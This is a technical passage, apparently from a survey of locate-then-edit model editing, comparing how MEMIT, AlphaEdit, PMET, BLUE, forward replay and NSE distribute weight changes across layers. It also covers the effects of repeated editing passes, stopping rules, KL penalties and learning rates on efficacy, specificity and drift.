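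| | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between a change and its effect at layer 8 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Gap left if half of each share arrives | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Gap left if that half also shrinks by the cosine | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Gap left as measured | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.36 |

The second and third rows are calculations, and the third matches the measurements more closely than one would expect from such a crude calculation. It treats the cosine as the fraction of a change that remains effective, ignores sideways movement and any growth or shrinkage on the way, and takes the figure of one half from AlphaEdit. Still, it suggests that most of the gap arises because changes are only partly delivered and turn on the way.

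Chen and colleagues found a similar loss of direction with AlphaEdit. The cosine was multiplied by about 0.73 at each layer, which would give a cosine of 0.28 for a change made at layer 4.

Editing more layers helps, with diminishing returns. Chen and colleagues extended the edit from layer 8 alone to layers 7 and 8, then 6 to 8, then 4 to 8. The gap shrank each time but never closed. Liu and colleagues measured a gap of 0.55 with layer 8 alone, so adding four layers only reduced it to 0.36.

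An edit can succeed when the state moves only two-thirds of the way to its target because, as Chen and colleagues note, editing methods set the target further away than the new answer requires. The methods fix this margin in advance, without checking how much of the change the edit will achieve.

### Why direction limits the step size

A small change δ in one layer's output changes the residual stream at the last edited layer by Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the later state with respect to the earlier output. The residual stream carries δ forward unchanged, so J is the identity matrix plus a term for how the layers in between change their outputs in response.

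The shares assume that Jδ points the same way as δ. Liu and colleagues show that this holds only if δ is an eigenvector of J with a positive eigenvalue. There is little reason to expect δ to be one, because J depends only on the layers between the two points, while the direction of δ depends on the layers above the edit, through the target state, and on those below it, through the current hidden state.

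A milder condition is enough for some progress. The effect has a positive component along δ whenever δᵀJδ is positive, which holds for every δ if the symmetric part of J, (J + Jᵀ)/2, is positive definite. Liu and colleagues argue that trained networks often satisfy this condition because training favours smooth and stable mappings, but that it becomes less likely the further apart the layers are. The positive cosines in the table are consistent with this argument, but they are averages, so there could still be failures on individual facts.

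A positive cosine still doesn't make every step safe. Let c be the cosine between a shift at layer 8 and the remaining gap, and let t be the shift's length as a fraction of that gap. The new distance to the target, as a fraction of the old, is

√(1 − 2tc + t²)

This is smallest at t = c and exceeds 1 when t is greater than 2c. At layer 4, c = 0.34, so even the best shift leaves 94% of the gap, and any shift longer than 68% of the gap increases the distance. Liu and colleagues recommend small steps for this reason, but they point out that the editor sets the length of the change at layer 4 and cannot directly control its length at layer 8.

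Another test removed the shares, so each layer's update was meant to close the whole remaining gap, as in an ordinary first pass of block coordinate descent. The gap after layers 4 to 8 was 1.19, 0.90, 0.74, 0.56 and 0.23. The first update moved the model away from its target, but the pass ended closer to it than with shares. If the changes simply added up and each layer achieved half of its intended change, the final gap would have been 0.03. The larger updates may also disturb more unrelated knowledge, which the gap does not measure.

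Side effects can also combine across layers, so checking each layer's update on its own can miss them. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that MEMIT edits harm calibration, so that the answers in which the model is most confident are less reliably its best. The experiment added subsets of the five layers' weight changes to the unedited model. All five together reduced a dispersion ratio from 1 to 0.62. Any single change left it between 0.97 and 1.03, and the five separate effects added up to a drop of only about 0.03.

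### Giving the first and last layers their own targets

One response is to change the shares. PMET, a relative of MEMIT, gives the early layers larger shares by dividing the gap by the square root of the number of layers left. In the lossless arithmetic above, this would cut the final gap from 0.25 to 0.13. On 2,000 sequential edits to Llama-3-8B, PMET does much better than MEMIT, with 99.5% efficacy and 76.1% specificity. But it also computes its targets differently, so the shares may not be the main cause. *Hierarchical Orthogonal Residual Spread for Precise Massive Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes making the shares of neighbouring layers orthogonal to avoid redundant changes.

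Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, stopped dividing the change into shares. They first placed each layer's intended new output directly into the model, so that an imperfect weight update could not affect the result. This raised the probability of the new answer by nearly 1 at the last edited layer, but by less than 0.1 at the first edited layer in all three models tested. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because the first layer's share is by design only a fifth or a sixth of the full change. The cosines are better evidence that the direction is wrong.

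In their next experiment, they worked upwards through the layers and computed a separate target for each one by gradient descent, stopping whenever the loss fell below 0.05. On Llama-3-8B, this took 25 steps at layer 4, 11.1 on average at layer 5, 0.6 at layer 6 and none at layers 7 and 8. On GPT-J, it took 10.5 steps at the first layer and 1.7 at the second. Two layers with their own targets were therefore enough to produce the new answers.

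Li and colleagues' method, BLUE (Boundary Layer UpdatE), therefore edits only the first and last of the usual layers and finds a target for each. In a trial of 3,000 edits on Llama-3-8B, layers 4 and 8 were the best pair for all four editors they combined with BLUE.

When 2,000 facts were edited sequentially in Llama-3-8B, BLUE raised MEMIT's efficacy from 65.7% to 99.6%, its generalisation from 64.7% to 94.1% and its specificity from 51.6% to 83.8%. Li and colleagues report an average improvement of 35.6% across editors, models and datasets, but most of it comes from editors that had been failing. With BLUE, AlphaEdit improved by an average of 2.5% on Llama-3-8B, 4.0% on GPT-2 XL and 0.03% on GPT-J.

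With 10,000 facts in one batch, BLUE often improved generalisation but reduced specificity. For MEMIT on GPT-J, generalisation rose from 87.1% to 97.4%, while specificity fell from 74.1% to 64.9%. Evidently, two well-targeted updates can write the new facts more strongly without better protecting the old ones.

The effect on editing time probably depends on batch size. Finding two targets per fact roughly doubles the time spent on the slowest stage, an objection that Liu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both raise. But Li and colleagues measured shorter editing times in nearly every case. They edited one fact at a time, so updating fewer layers saved work on every fact. In a large batch, each layer needs only one update for all the facts, and the target search takes most of the time, as it did in MEMIT's 10,000-fact run.

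### Forward replay

Targets found separately for each layer may also be incompatible. Many hidden states can produce the same answer, so the target for layer 8 may not be the state the model would reach there if layer 4 met its target.

Liu and colleagues avoid this by computing a target only at the first edited layer. They put that target into the model, run it forward, and use the resulting hidden states at layers 5 to 8 as the targets for those layers. Because the model's own computation produces these targets, they are compatible with one another and already include whatever the intermediate layers do to the change. The method adds a forward run through four layers.

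The gap to the layer 8 target fell to 0.37 after the first update, then to 0.15, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03. The scores also improved, as shown in the comparison below for 2,000 CounterFact facts edited into Llama-3-8B in one batch. The KL divergence is for prompts that the edit should not affect, so lower is better.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 97.4% | 78.7% | 0.41 |
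| BLUE | 98.4% | 90.0% | 0.35 |
| MEMIT with forward replay | 99.9% | 93.0% | 0.34 |

On zsRE, the reduction in KL divergence was larger, from 0.60 with MEMIT to 0.09 with forward replay. On GPT-J with CounterFact, the reduction was negligible, from 0.44 to 0.42. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that forward replay concentrates most of the change in the early layers and that nobody has yet found a principled way to divide the change among layers.

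### Better targets leave the weight update unchanged

Chen and colleagues object that BLUE and forward replay correct only the targets. Each weight change still comes from a local least-squares problem that balances the edit against preservation, and no stage optimises the combined effect of all the changes. In their measurements, each layer still made only about half of its requested change with forward-replay targets, just as with the usual shares. They propose optimising the updates at all layers together.

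Each update does fall short of its target, as the objection says, but the whole edit can still come close. Under forward replay, each layer's update targets the entire remaining gap. Halving the gap five times leaves about 0.03 of the original, which is what Liu and colleagues measured. Later layers make up for the shortfall of earlier ones, as long as their targets point in the right direction.

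The objection is stronger when edits are made in sequence. Chen and colleagues tested forward replay on 2,000 facts in 20 batches. On Llama-3-8B it performed about as well as AlphaEdit, with 98.4% efficacy and 68.4% specificity. On GPT-J it did worse than AlphaEdit, with 64.1% specificity against 75.5%. Chen and colleagues developed a competing method, and they had no published results for forward replay in this setting to compare with theirs. BLUE combined with AlphaEdit did better than forward replay in sequential editing, with 75.2% specificity on both models.

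Both repairs also keep the single upward pass, so neither goes back to reduce the update at layer 4 if it is larger than necessary once layer 8 has changed.

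## What happens when the pass is repeated

The simplest way to close the gap that one pass leaves is to run the editor again on the edited model. Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, tried this with three multi-layer editors (MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit) and with ROME, on four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They call each run an iteration, which for the multi-layer editors consists of a new search for the target states followed by one pass over the edited layers.

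Each experiment edited the same 1,000 facts as one batch in every pass, for up to ten passes. Almost all the results are averages over three non-overlapping samples of facts. The experiments varied the number of passes but kept the hyperparameters, including the learning rate and the weight of the KL penalty, at the defaults of EasyEdit, a public library of editing methods.

Their main scores are stricter than the usual CounterFact ones. An edit counts as accurate only if the new answer is the model's most likely next token, and a neighbouring prompt counts as preserved only if the model's original answer is still the most likely. To measure drift outside the edited topics, they computed perplexity on 50 short texts from pretraining corpora, averaging 22 tokens each.

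### The second pass brings most of the gain

The pattern is clearest for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL. The last column is the average, over the edited facts, of one divided by the probability of the new answer. It would be 1 if the model gave every new answer a probability of 1.

| Pass | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Probe perplexity | Perplexity of the new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.0% | 0.0% | | 54.7 | 326,000 |
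| 1 | 79.0% | 22.0% | 75.0% | 58.7 | 11,361 |
| 2 | 98.7% | 33.7% | 70.3% | 60.5 | 78 |
| 3 | 99.3% | 35.3% | 69.3% | 61.6 | 10 |
| 4 | 99.7% | 35.7% | 68.7% | 62.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 35.7% | 68.7% | 63.3 | |

The second pass raised efficacy by almost 20 points and lowered specificity by less than 5. The third and fourth passes together raised efficacy by one point and generalisation by two, and lowered specificity by a further 1.7 points. The fifth pass changed none of the three scores, but probe perplexity still rose by about as much as in the fourth.

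Much of this does not show up in the looser scores, which only test whether the right answer is more probable than its rival. On those scores, specificity stayed at 99% through all five passes, and efficacy started at 92.7%.

PMET on GPT-2 XL gained even more efficacy from repetition. The other combinations of model and editor gained less, mostly because the first pass had left less room for improvement. The table compares the first pass with the pass at which Baghel and colleagues' stopping rule, explained below, ended the run.

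| Model and editor | Passes | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Probe perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, PMET | 1 → 10 | 21.7 → 99.3% | 3.0 → 24.7% | 91.7 → 75.3% | 55.6 → 63.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 1 → 2 | 98.0 → 99.0% | 33.0 → 36.0% | 63.0 → 59.0% | 59.4 → 60.8 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 1 → 2 | 99.0 → 99.3% | 75.0 → 80.7% | 69.3 → 66.3% | 42.2 → 43.9 |
| GPT-J, PMET | 1 → 3 | 98.0 → 99.0% | 76.0 → 76.7% | 68.3 → 68.3% | 41.3 → 41.2 |
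| Llama-2-7B, PMET | 1 → 2 | 94.3 → 95.3% | 68.3 → 70.0% | 76.3 → 75.3% | 30.7 → 30.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, AlphaEdit | 1 → 2 | 94.3 → 100% | 47.7 → 67.7% | 59.0 → 51.7% | 30.8 → 31.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT | 1 → 3 | 96.3 → 100% | 52.7 → 68.7% | 81.0 → 74.7% | 72.1 → 72.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit | 1 → 3 | 94.7 → 100% | 50.3 → 68.0% | 76.0 → 67.3% | 71.8 → 72.3 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 38 percentage points in the harmonic mean of the three scores comes from PMET on GPT-2 XL. The first pass there had written barely a fifth of the facts, so further passes mostly repaired a failed edit. On GPT-J, where one pass already wrote 98% or 99% of the facts, further passes raised efficacy by at most one percentage point.

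On the two Llama models, a second pass improves generalisation more than efficacy. AlphaEdit gained about 20 points on paraphrases with Llama-2 and 18 with Llama-3.1, while efficacy rose by only 5 or 6. An edit can succeed on its own prompt by a small margin, and a second pass seems to widen that margin enough for the edit to still work when the prompt is reworded.

Specificity fell wherever the edit became noticeably stronger. AlphaEdit lost between 4 and 9 points despite its projection. On Llama-3.1, probe perplexity barely changed, so most of the damage was to facts resembling the edited ones, and a test on ordinary text would not have detected it.

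Whether higher efficacy and generalisation are worth the loss of specificity depends on what the edit is for. On zsRE, MEMIT took three passes to raise efficacy on GPT-2 XL from 69% to 100% and generalisation from 58.7% to 88%, but specificity fell from 32.3% to 23.3%. The harmonic mean of the three scores fell from 48.3% to 46.7%.

### A second pass that destroyed the model

MEMIT on Llama-2-7B is the exception, because the second pass damaged the model. After the first pass, efficacy was 91.7%, generalisation 70.3%, specificity 29.3% and probe perplexity 42. After the second, efficacy was 14.3%, specificity 6.7% and perplexity about 9,370. Over three more passes, perplexity reached 76,000 and efficacy recovered only to 38%. On zsRE, the second pass also cut efficacy, from 79.5% to 6.5%.

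On the usual CounterFact scores, this would have looked like a moderate setback. Efficacy fell from 98% to 79%, while specificity rose from 67.3% to 70.7%. These scores depend only on which of two answers the model ranks higher, and a broken model will often still rank the right one higher.

The first pass on Llama-2 already showed signs of trouble, raising probe perplexity by 37%, from 30.6 to 42.1. The first MEMIT pass raised it by 6% or 7% on the two GPT models and by less than 1% on Llama-3.1, and PMET and AlphaEdit barely changed it on Llama-2. Specificity after the first pass was also less than half of what PMET achieved on Llama-2.

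Baghel and colleagues did not find the cause, but they suspect something in how Llama-2 was trained, combined with MEMIT's less targeted weight updates. Neither factor is enough alone, since Llama-2 did not collapse under repeated passes with the other two multi-layer editors, and the other three models did not collapse under repeated passes with MEMIT. The paper counts collapses in 5 of its 15 settings, but four of those used ROME, which had already ruined each model on its first pass through the 1,000 facts. The fifth was the only collapse among the 11 settings with a multi-layer editor.

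One in eleven is still too many for a second pass to run unattended. Keeping a copy of the edited matrices from the previous pass is easy and would have saved this edit.

### Why the weight update accounts for most of the gain

An edit can fail because the target state does not produce the new answer, or because the weight changes do not bring the model to that state. Placing the target state directly into the model and comparing the result with that of the edited weights can distinguish the two causes.

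For MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, the target was good from the start. With the target in place, the perplexity of the new answers was 1.04 on the first pass and 1.02 on the fourth. With the states that the edited weights actually produced, perplexity was 11,361 after the first pass and 1.5 after the fourth. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from getting closer to the target. Baghel and colleagues also found that accuracy on the facts that had failed after the first pass rose much faster over later passes than average accuracy did.

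By contrast, PMET's first targets on GPT-2 XL gave a perplexity of 12,599 even when placed directly into the model. This fell to 1,333, 98 and 16 over the next three passes. So the first search had failed for some facts, and part of the improvement came from searching again.

Finding MEMIT's targets once and repeating only the weight updates would save time, but when Baghel and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 XL, efficacy fell after the second pass. At the timings Meng and colleagues reported for 10,000 facts on GPT-J, four passes would take about 30 hours with a full search each, against 10 hours with a single search. In the GPT-2 XL test, efficacy over five passes was 79%, 89%, 68%, 41% and 20%. Specificity fell from 75% to 37%, and probe perplexity rose from 58 to 602.

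This is puzzling because the algorithm for block coordinate descent also keeps its targets fixed. If each pass measures the remaining distance to a fixed target, the updates should shrink as that distance does. Baghel and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting from "repeated use of the same update". If they mean this literally, and each pass aimed for the full original displacement again without subtracting what earlier passes had achieved, the edit would overshoot. Suppose each pass achieves two-thirds of the intended displacement, roughly the share measured for AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B. The state would then have moved 1.33 times the intended displacement after two passes and 3.3 times after five. One would expect efficacy to peak at the second pass and then collapse.

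The paper gives no distances for this experiment, so the explanation remains a guess. Another possible explanation is that the weight changes also alter the hidden states of other tokens in the prompt, so a target found before those changes may no longer produce the same answer afterward.

A fresh search starts from the state that the model now reaches. If the new answer is already almost certain, the loss is close to its minimum, so the search should move the state only slightly and the next weight update has little to change for that fact. Repeated searches thus tend to leave successfully edited facts alone, without anyone having to identify them.

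### A reference that moves with every pass

Fresh searches also have a drawback. In Baghel and colleagues' procedure, the KL penalty in the target search at pass k uses the predictions of the model produced by the first k − 1 passes as its reference. If the first pass made the model treat the iPad as a kind of car, the KL penalty in the second pass would penalise a move back towards the original meaning.

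The preservation term's reference also moves, as in the two-number example, so nothing in the objective corrects an early update that was too large.

The measurements are consistent with a moving reference. On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT's probe perplexity kept climbing after efficacy had levelled off. On GPT-J, it rose from 39.8 before editing to 42.2 after the first pass and 47.2 after the fifth, while efficacy gained less than one point between the first and fifth passes. With PMET, perplexity on GPT-J stayed at about 41 throughout, so a moving reference does not always lead to a steady rise. Baghel and colleagues did not run the same passes with a fixed reference, so their results do not show how much of the drift is avoidable.

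They did test another way of protecting neighbouring facts. When an edit is meant to make the model say that Honda produces the iPad, the search can also be required to keep Apple as the producer of the iPhone 11. Adding one such neighbour per fact to the target loss raised MEMIT's specificity on GPT-2 XL from 52% to 86% after four passes, while generalisation fell from 38% to 36%. On GPT-J, specificity rose from 63% to 81% after two passes. These figures come from smaller sets of facts with suitable neighbours, 739 for GPT-2 XL and 960 for GPT-J, and are not comparable with those in the tables above.

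With this addition, specificity on GPT-2 XL no longer fell with more passes. It was 87% after both the first and the fifth, so the extra term preserved the facts it was designed to preserve. But drift showed up in probe perplexity, which rose from 57.6 to 66.7 over those passes, more than it did without the neighbours.

### The rule for stopping

Baghel and colleagues end the run when the edited weights do almost as well as the targets they were aiming at. Let p(target) be the perplexity of the new answers with the target states placed in the model, and p(reached) the perplexity after the weight update. The rule is to stop when

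|p(reached) − p(target)| ≤ 1

where, for m facts,

p = (1/m) Σᵢ 1 / P(new answer to fact i)

Because p averages the reciprocals of the new answers' probabilities, the hardest facts dominate it. Among 1,000 facts, one with a probability of one in ten million adds 10,000 to the average. MEMIT's average of 11,361 after its first pass could come from one or two such facts in each sample. When p(target) is close to 1, a single fact with a probability below about one in a thousand keeps the run from stopping.

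The rule is therefore much stricter than the efficacy score. On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT had written 98.7% of its facts after two passes, but the difference was still 77. The next two passes mainly helped a few facts that were hard to write, and they harmed every unrelated fact.

Baghel and colleagues compared their rule with two alternatives. The first stops when the difference fails to shrink and restores the previous weights. It ended PMET's run on GPT-J after one pass, because the difference rose from 1.15 to 4.23 before falling to 0.05. The second stops once p(reached) changes by at most 1 between passes, which requires at least two passes and usually took one more than their own rule. They judge their rule the most effective, but overall accuracy scores under the three rules differ by less than two points, and in some cases the second alternative scored slightly higher.

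None of the three accounts for unwanted change. On zsRE, PMET's overall score on GPT-2 XL peaked at the third pass, but editing continued to the sixth under the rule. On Llama-2, the difference after MEMIT's first pass was 199, so the rule required a second pass, which destroyed the model.

A run can also narrowly miss the fixed threshold and then deteriorate. PMET with neighbouring facts on Llama-2 had an efficacy of 96% after two passes. The difference was 1.84, 1.57 and 1.23 over passes two to four, then jumped to 185. The run continued to its limit of ten passes, when efficacy was 62% and probe perplexity had risen from 30 to 1,414. A threshold of 2 would have ended the run at the second pass, before any of this damage.

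The rule also checks only that two numbers are close, so it can be met when both are bad. PMET on Llama-3.1 met it after three passes with an efficacy accuracy of 1%, meaning the new answers were almost never the model's first choice. The looser efficacy score was 98%, and a gap that large may point to a scoring problem, but either way the rule does not test for low accuracy. Any practical version also needs a direct check of efficacy and a limit on drift.

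### Repeating the pass only for the facts that need it

If a few difficult facts are the reason for another pass, the pass could be restricted to them. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models*, do this in a method called NSE. After each round over the edited layers, they compute the squared distance between each fact's target state z and the state h that the model now reaches. Facts with

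‖z − h‖² < α

are finished. The others form a smaller batch for the next round, until none remain or the rounds reach a limit. The threshold α differs from model to model.

NSE also computes every target with the model's original weights, keeping a copy of them for the matrices it edits. It therefore uses the same reference even after many batches of other facts have changed the model. The targets stay the same from one round to the next, and each round aims to close only the remaining gap. Each update changes only the weights for the neurons (here, the entries of the key) that are most active for the facts being edited.

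Jiang and colleagues tested NSE on 2,000 CounterFact facts in 20 successive batches, using the standard scores. On Llama-3-8B, NSE reached 96.1% efficacy, 78.4% generalisation and 87.7% specificity, which were 30, 14 and 36 points higher than MEMIT's scores. On GPT-J, NSE had higher specificity than MEMIT (79.0% against 63.6%) but lower generalisation (91.9% against 95.5%).

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the repeated rounds. To do that, Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2024) removed one component at a time in the preprint of the same paper. The entries below give the resulting change in score, in percentage points.

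| Model | Component removed | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Repeated rounds | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Repeated rounds | −1.1 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| GPT-J | Repeated rounds | −0.9 | −1.3 | −1.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Targets from original weights | +2.8 | +12.8 | −11.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Targets from original weights | +0.1 | +2.3 | −10.4 |
| GPT-J | Targets from original weights | +0.1 | +3.1 | −4.9 |

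Repeating the rounds added about a point of efficacy and did not reduce specificity on any of the three models. The gain was much smaller than the 20 points in Baghel and colleagues' GPT-2 XL experiment, partly because NSE already scored between 95.7% and 98.7% on efficacy without repetition, which left less room to improve. The looser scoring also makes the measured difference smaller.

The experiment did not compare selecting difficult facts with repeating the rounds for every fact, so it does not show whether selection explains the lack of side effects. Selection also means that once a finished fact drops out of K₁, the edit loss no longer constrains it, and the next update may disturb it. Adding its key to the preservation term would protect it, as NSE does for facts from earlier batches in a sequence.

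The source of the targets had a far larger effect than the number of rounds. Targets computed from the current weights gave stronger edits than targets from the fixed reference, especially on Llama-3-8B, but lowered specificity by 5 to 11 points. On GPT-2 XL they also reduced fluency, an entropy score that falls when generated text becomes repetitive, from 623 to 531. The fixed reference is the better choice for most uses, unless success on paraphrases matters most.

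This result supports a fixed reference in general, but the reference in the ablation moved because 20 batches of different facts went into the model one after another, while Baghel and colleagues' reference moved because the same facts went in several times. Errors could build up similarly in both cases, but they have less opportunity to do so in a few passes over one batch. An obvious experiment would be to run Baghel and colleagues' procedure with the KL penalty's reference predictions computed from the original weights.

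### Statistics that go out of date

Even with a fixed reference for the targets, the stored matrix C of ordinary keys can go out of date at some layers. C usually comes from the unedited model, but a change at one layer shifts the ordinary keys at the layers above it.

Suppose that an ordinary key at some later layer was k when C was computed and is now k + e. The preservation term charges the update Δ for the disturbance ‖Δk‖², but the disturbance that actually occurs is

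‖Δk + Δe‖²

The error e matters most in directions that ordinary keys used to avoid. The penalty is weak there, so the update can be large, and if e points in such a direction, the disturbance may be many times what the penalty accounted for. AlphaEdit uses these directions by design, and its projection makes ΔPk nearly zero for the old keys but does not limit ΔPe.

Every edited layer except the lowest has this problem, even in a single pass, because the layers beneath it change. Later passes make it worse because the higher layers start from keys that earlier passes have already shifted. This might contribute to the loss of specificity that AlphaEdit showed in every repeated run, though the same loss would occur if the keys of neighbouring facts were never well protected.

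The remedy is to recompute C by running the reference text through the edited model, at least once per pass and ideally before each layer's update, which requires only forward runs. The recomputed C can describe the current model's keys while the penalty still applies to the total weight change since the original model. If the first pass has already damaged the model, as it did Llama-2, recomputing C would not undo the damage, and restoring the earlier weights is safer.

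### Passes over layers and epochs over facts

"Repeating the edit" can also mean going through the facts again, which is a separate choice from repeating the pass. In machine learning, an epoch uses every training example once, whereas a pass goes through the edited layers once. MEMIT makes one pass and has no epochs in the usual sense, since each layer's formula uses all the facts in a batch together. Fine-tuning a single matrix for ten epochs, by contrast, involves no passes over layers.

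Baghel and colleagues' ROME results should be grouped with the results on epochs. ROME changes one layer and writes one fact at a time, so each iteration in their experiments made 1,000 consecutive edits to the same matrix. ROME collapsed on the first run, which shows how badly it handles long sequences of facts but is not evidence about the effect of returning to a layer after the other layers have changed.

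The order of the facts raises the same issue as the order of the layers. A depth-first editor trains on one fact until it is fully learned and then moves on, while a breadth-first editor takes a small step on every fact and repeats the cycle. The depth-first editor does not retrain an early fact when later facts overwrite it, just as a single pass over the layers does not undo a change to the first layer that later layers have made unnecessary. The breadth-first editor returns to every fact in each epoch.

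Sequential editing finishes each batch before starting the next. When 2,000 facts arrive in 20 batches, a second pass over the layers during batch 20 will strengthen the facts in that batch, but its edit loss doesn't include the facts from batch 1. If those earlier edits have weakened, the editor has to include them in the current batch or run through the earlier batches again.

An edit made with gradient steps can involve both kinds of repetition, since each visit to a layer may run for several epochs over the facts and the pass through all the layers may be repeated. One pass with ten epochs per layer processes the facts as often as five passes with two epochs per layer, but only the repeated passes can adjust the lower layers to changes in the higher ones. A report of such an edit should therefore give the number of epochs per visit, the number of passes and the number of facts in each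 gradient step.

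## Choosing learning rate, steps per layer and KL weight together

The four main settings for an edit made with gradient steps are the number of passes, the number of steps at each visit to a layer, the learning rate, and the weight of the KL penalty. Passes, steps and learning rate together limit how far the weights can move. The KL weight and its reference determine where the weights stop moving, if the run is long enough. Tuning one setting while the others stay at their defaults can therefore be misleading. For example, a KL weight that seems harmless after five steps may limit the edit after fifty. A second pass may help only because the learning rate was too low.

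### Half-size steps

In the two-number example, smaller steps need more passes to close the same share of the gap. Under the moving reference, each pass penalises only its own changes. If each visit makes half of the change that would minimise the objective, the gap falls to 0.502, 0.252 and 0.126 over three passes. One full-size pass leaves a gap of 0.168, which takes about 2.6 half-size passes to reach.

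| | Gap, full-size steps | a² + b², full-size steps | Gap, half-size steps | a² + b², half-size steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pass 1 | 0.168 | 0.613 | 0.502 | 0.188 |
| After pass 2 | 0.028 | 0.837 | 0.252 | 0.424 |
| After pass 3 | 0.005 | 0.878 | 0.126 | 0.578 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.887 | 0 | 0.757 |

Three half-size passes leave a smaller gap and a smaller a² + b² than one full-size pass. With smaller steps, more of the edit is made through b, which can close the gap with a smaller change. An experiment that compares one pass with three at the same learning rate therefore changes both how often the editor returns to each layer and how far the weights can move in total.

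Step size matters less when the reference is fixed. Half-size steps give successive gaps of 0.502, 0.335 and 0.279, approaching the same limit of 0.251 as full-size steps. Passes and learning rate then affect only how soon the gap nears its limit. The penalty weight determines the limit itself, and doubling that weight from 0.5 to 1 raises the limit from 0.251 to 0.402.

With a moving reference, the same doubling leaves the final gap at zero but slows the approach to it, much as a lower learning rate would. The gap is 0.336 after one pass and 0.113 after two. A penalty weight tuned with one kind of reference is therefore a poor guide to the weight needed with the other.

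### When the KL penalty begins to act

When the edited model matches its reference, KL divergence is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, give an approximation for small changes:

KL ≈ ½ Σ Fᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ²

Here Δᵢⱼ is the change to one weight, and Fᵢⱼ, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. Doubling every change quadruples the penalty, and very small changes add almost nothing to it.

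The KL weight has no effect on the first gradient step after the reference is set. If the reference is reset at the start of every pass and each visit takes a single step, the penalty has no effect on the first layer, and at later layers it depends only on changes made to lower layers earlier in the same pass. Raising the KL weight tenfold would make little difference. With twenty steps per visit, the weight affects nineteen of the steps at the first layer.

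A high KL weight also limits the learning rate. Plain gradient descent is stable only when the learning rate is below 2 divided by the largest curvature of the objective, and the penalty adds curvature. In the example, the curvature for b alone is 3, so the learning rate must stay below 0.67. With a penalty weight of 5 instead of 0.5, the curvature is 12 and the limit is 0.17. Above the limit, b swings back and forth by growing amounts. A stronger penalty would make this worse, although the damage can look like the result of too weak a penalty.

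### Published settings as a starting point

MEMIT's settings for the target search are the usual place to start, although they date from 2022 and do not apply to the weights. On GPT-J, MEMIT takes 25 steps at a learning rate of 0.5 and caps the change at three quarters of the hidden state's norm. On the larger GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, it takes 20 steps at the same learning rate and caps the change at three tenths of the norm.

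Recent papers still use similar values. *ManiEdit* (2026) lists 25 steps at a learning rate of 0.5 and a KL weight of 0.0625, but allows a change of up to four times the norm. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) uses 50 steps at 0.2 with the same KL weight, and FisherEdit uses 25 steps at 0.1. *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers* (2025) also uses 0.2 for MEMIT in its Catalan experiments, chosen after a search in which the learning rate had a stronger effect than other settings.

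MEMIT's code takes these steps with Adam, whose step size depends little on the size of the gradient, so the number of steps times the learning rate is a rough ceiling on how far each entry of the vector can move. This ceiling is 12.5 for MEMIT on GPT-J, 10 for the 50-step setting and 2.5 for FisherEdit. MEMIT's cap on the length of the whole change may take effect long before any entry reaches its ceiling. At a learning rate of 0.5, Adam's first step changes each of the 4,096 entries in a GPT-J hidden state by about 0.5, which gives a change of length about 32. This exceeds the cap if the original state is shorter than about 43. The cap then sets the length of the change, and a slightly lower learning rate would not shorten it.

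Because Adam's steps have a nearly constant size, a learning rate that suits one model can be far too high for another with smaller weights or embeddings. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) trained a prefix of continuous vectors while leaving the model's weights unchanged. A learning rate tuned on GPT-2 XL diverged on Llama 3, whose input embeddings have a standard deviation about five times smaller than GPT-2 XL's. Making the learning rate proportional to that standard deviation fixed the problem. For an edit, the natural equivalent is to make it proportional to the standard deviation of the weights in the edited matrix.

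Gradient steps on the weights need much lower learning rates than the target search. Among the methods *ManiEdit* compares, UnKE takes up to 50 steps at 2 × 10⁻⁴ on one layer, and FT-UKE takes 10 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁴ on one down-projection matrix. The fine-tuning baseline in the retention study takes at most 25 Adam steps at 5 × 10⁻⁵. If all three use Adam, no weight can move by much more than 0.01, 0.005 and 0.00125 respectively. These methods visit their layer once, so an editor that makes four passes could start with a quarter of the steps per visit to keep the same limit on how far each weight can move.

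If Adam's state is reset at every visit to a block, as in BAdam, the first step of each visit moves almost every weight by the full learning rate, however small the gradient. A late pass can therefore disturb the weights even when little is left to correct, which is a reason to lower the learning rate from pass to pass.

### More drift for the same fall in loss

A lower learning rate may reduce drift even when the edit succeeds equally well. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about one billion parameters on conversation data at a range of learning rates. Among models with equal training loss, those trained at higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general ability. Their hidden states had also rotated further from those of the original model, as measured by the average angle between the main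 directions of the two sets of hidden states.

To explain this, Rofin and colleagues measured the loss and the angle at points along individual steps early in training. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance along the step, while the loss fell by less with each further increment. A step twice as long therefore causes about twice the drift but less than twice the improvement.
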